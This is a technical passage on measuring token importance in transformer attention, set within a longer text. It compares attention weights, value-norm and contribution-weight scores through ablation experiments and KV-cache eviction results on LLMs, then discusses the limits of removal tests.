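In a paper at ICML 2026, Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested contribution weights by removing projected value vectors from Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. The models read texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages). For each token in each head, they averaged the measure over all positions that can read the token. They then set the highest-ranked vectors in each layer to zero and let the change carry through to later layers. If a measure identifies what the model needs, this should raise perplexity sharply. They also removed the lowest-ranked vectors, which should make little difference.

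Attention weights did worst in both versions of the test. Multiplying them by norms helped, and dividing the product by the length of the layer's output helped slightly more. Contribution weights, which also account for direction, did best and brought the largest single improvement. They also did best on multiple-choice and other question-answering tasks, where Llama-3.1-8B kept its normal accuracy at higher removal rates when vectors were discarded according to their contribution weights.

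DeepSeek-7B departed briefly from this order when its top-ranked vectors were removed on web pages. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone used one cut-off for the whole model instead of one per layer, the gap narrowed and contribution weights no longer led in every condition.

Contribution weights probably beat norms partly because this test removes many vectors at once. Zeroing one vector moves the output by exactly its weighted norm, but when several are zeroed together, their effects can cancel. Suppose that the output lies along the first axis and two tokens add (0, 1) and (0, −1). Removing both changes nothing. Norm-based analysis gives each token a score of 1, while contribution weights give each 0. Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not test this explanation.

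All of these results exclude attention sinks, because removing a sink damages the model far more than removing an ordinary token. In an appendix, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also allowed the test to remove sinks. Removing the vectors with the highest attention weights then made the models collapse at once, whereas removing those with the highest contribution weights, which rank sinks lower, raised perplexity more gradually. They treat this as a failure of attention weights, since sinks carry little content.

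By the main test's criterion, however, a sharper rise in perplexity means a better measure, so attention weights would be the better measure in this comparison. The collapse also shows that the models depend on the sinks' value vectors, even though those vectors are short. Contribution weights are therefore better at finding tokens that supply content, but not at finding everything the model needs to work. Removing the lowest-ranked vectors caused a related problem in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. Most measures ranked some of these sinks as unimportant, and the model's predictions deteriorated early.

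### Deleting tokens from the cache

The methods for shrinking the KV cache, discussed earlier in connection with norms, also test this question in practice. They select tokens to delete, and a bad selection lowers the model's scores on real tasks. Deleting a token blocks every later position from attending to it.

Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied each token's attention score by the length of its value vector, measured as the sum of the entries' absolute values. They added this factor to two existing methods. H2O ranks tokens by all the attention they have received, and Scissorhands counts only attention from recent positions. The models kept half of the cache for 16 tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-text tests, with these average scores:

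| Model | Existing method | Attention alone | With value norms | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | H2O | 31.8 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Scissorhands | 31.7 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | H2O | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | Scissorhands | 29.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |

Adding the norms improved the results on 12 to 14 of the 16 tasks, depending on the comparison, and recovered between about half and four fifths of the performance lost with the smaller cache. But Guo and colleagues also made the method always keep the first 20 tokens in Llama 2 and the first 40 in Vicuna, because selecting tokens by the new score would often have deleted sinks, which have short value vectors. The versions that used attention alone had no such rule, so some of the gain may come from keeping the start of the prompt, which can contain instructions.

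A score based on the error that deletion causes doesn't need a special rule for sinks. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, rank tokens by how far their deletion would move the head's output, using the formula given earlier for *DropKV*. The formula's factor α_j / (1 − α_j) is 0.25 for a weight of 0.2 but 9 for a weight of 0.9, so a strong sink will usually score highly even if its value vector is short. Goel and colleagues combined the formula with H2O and two other attention-based methods, TOVA and SnapKV. These are the LongBench averages for Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 49.2 with a full cache:

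| Existing method | 2,048 tokens, attention alone | With CAOTE | 4,096 tokens, attention alone | With CAOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 16.9 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
| TOVA | 37.5 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 42.2 |
| SnapKV | 39.6 | 40.1 | 45.2 | 45.3 |

The gains over H2O are very large, but H2O did unusually badly in this set-up. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, which used other models and larger caches relative to the text, H2O stayed within 1.5 points of the full cache. The gains over TOVA and SnapKV are less than one point and are probably more typical.

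The formula is exact only for one deleted token, one reader and one head, before the output matrix, but in these experiments the model deleted 128 tokens at a time, and H2O's accumulated scores are not the weights of any single reader. An approximate version, which replaces the head's weighted average with the plain average of the value vectors, did slightly better with SnapKV, at 40.7 and 45.8. The benefit seems to come more from including the values in some form than from calculating the error exactly.

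Even that benefit is not universal. *KVCompose* (2025), which builds composite cache entries, reports that value norms differ by up to a factor of about 100. It tested scores that multiply attention by the norm but kept attention alone as "a reliable and simple approach". Values are used in *SelKV* (2026), which scores tokens by their contribution, and in *DepthKV* (2026), which includes versions of H2O with and without value norms. Overall, the cache experiments support including values, but adding them to a good attention-based method usually brings only a small improvement.

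### Limits of removal tests

Part of the damage from zeroing may come from giving the model vectors unlike those in its training. In a model with value biases, such as BERT, zeroing the value vector of a token with an attention weight of 0.7 also removes 70% of the constant vector b_V W_O that the head normally adds. Zeroing many vectors in a layer also tends to shorten the attention output, so the vector already in the residual stream counts for more after the next normalisation. The ICML experiments did not compare zeroing with another kind of replacement that could separate these effects from the loss of information. Replacing vectors with their average would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because the average is usually shorter than a typical vector.

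Later layers can also hide an effect, as the backup heads did when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers. A token whose removal barely changes the prediction may therefore have contributed a lot in the original run. Value Zeroing avoids this problem by comparing vectors at the end of the same layer, but it can't show whether later layers use the difference.

Redundant tokens cause a similar difficulty even without compensation. If a biography contains six cues to a person's gender, each may look unimportant when removed alone because the other five remain, although removing all six would leave the model no basis for predicting gender. Removing tokens in groups addresses this, but the result then depends on how the tokens are grouped.

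Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model. Sentences with a single cue are a partial substitute, because we know which word the model must have used. But we don't know where the model keeps the information after reading it. By layer 8, other positions may also encode that "pictures" is plural, and the masked position could read this from any of them. So a measure could be right to give the cue's position a low score in that layer.

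The removal test at ICML also favours some measures by design. It zeroes the same projected value vectors from which three of its four measures are calculated, while the attention weights contain no information about those vectors. Blocking attention would suit the weights better, as the running example shows. Replacing words in the input is a more neutral test, and in BERT, norms and Value Zeroing did better than attention weights on that test too. But replacing words also changes the queries and keys, so the model may attend to different tokens. Value Zeroing keeps each layer's attention weights fixed, so it can't predict this shift, which may be one reason its correlation with the effect of replacing words was only 0.31.
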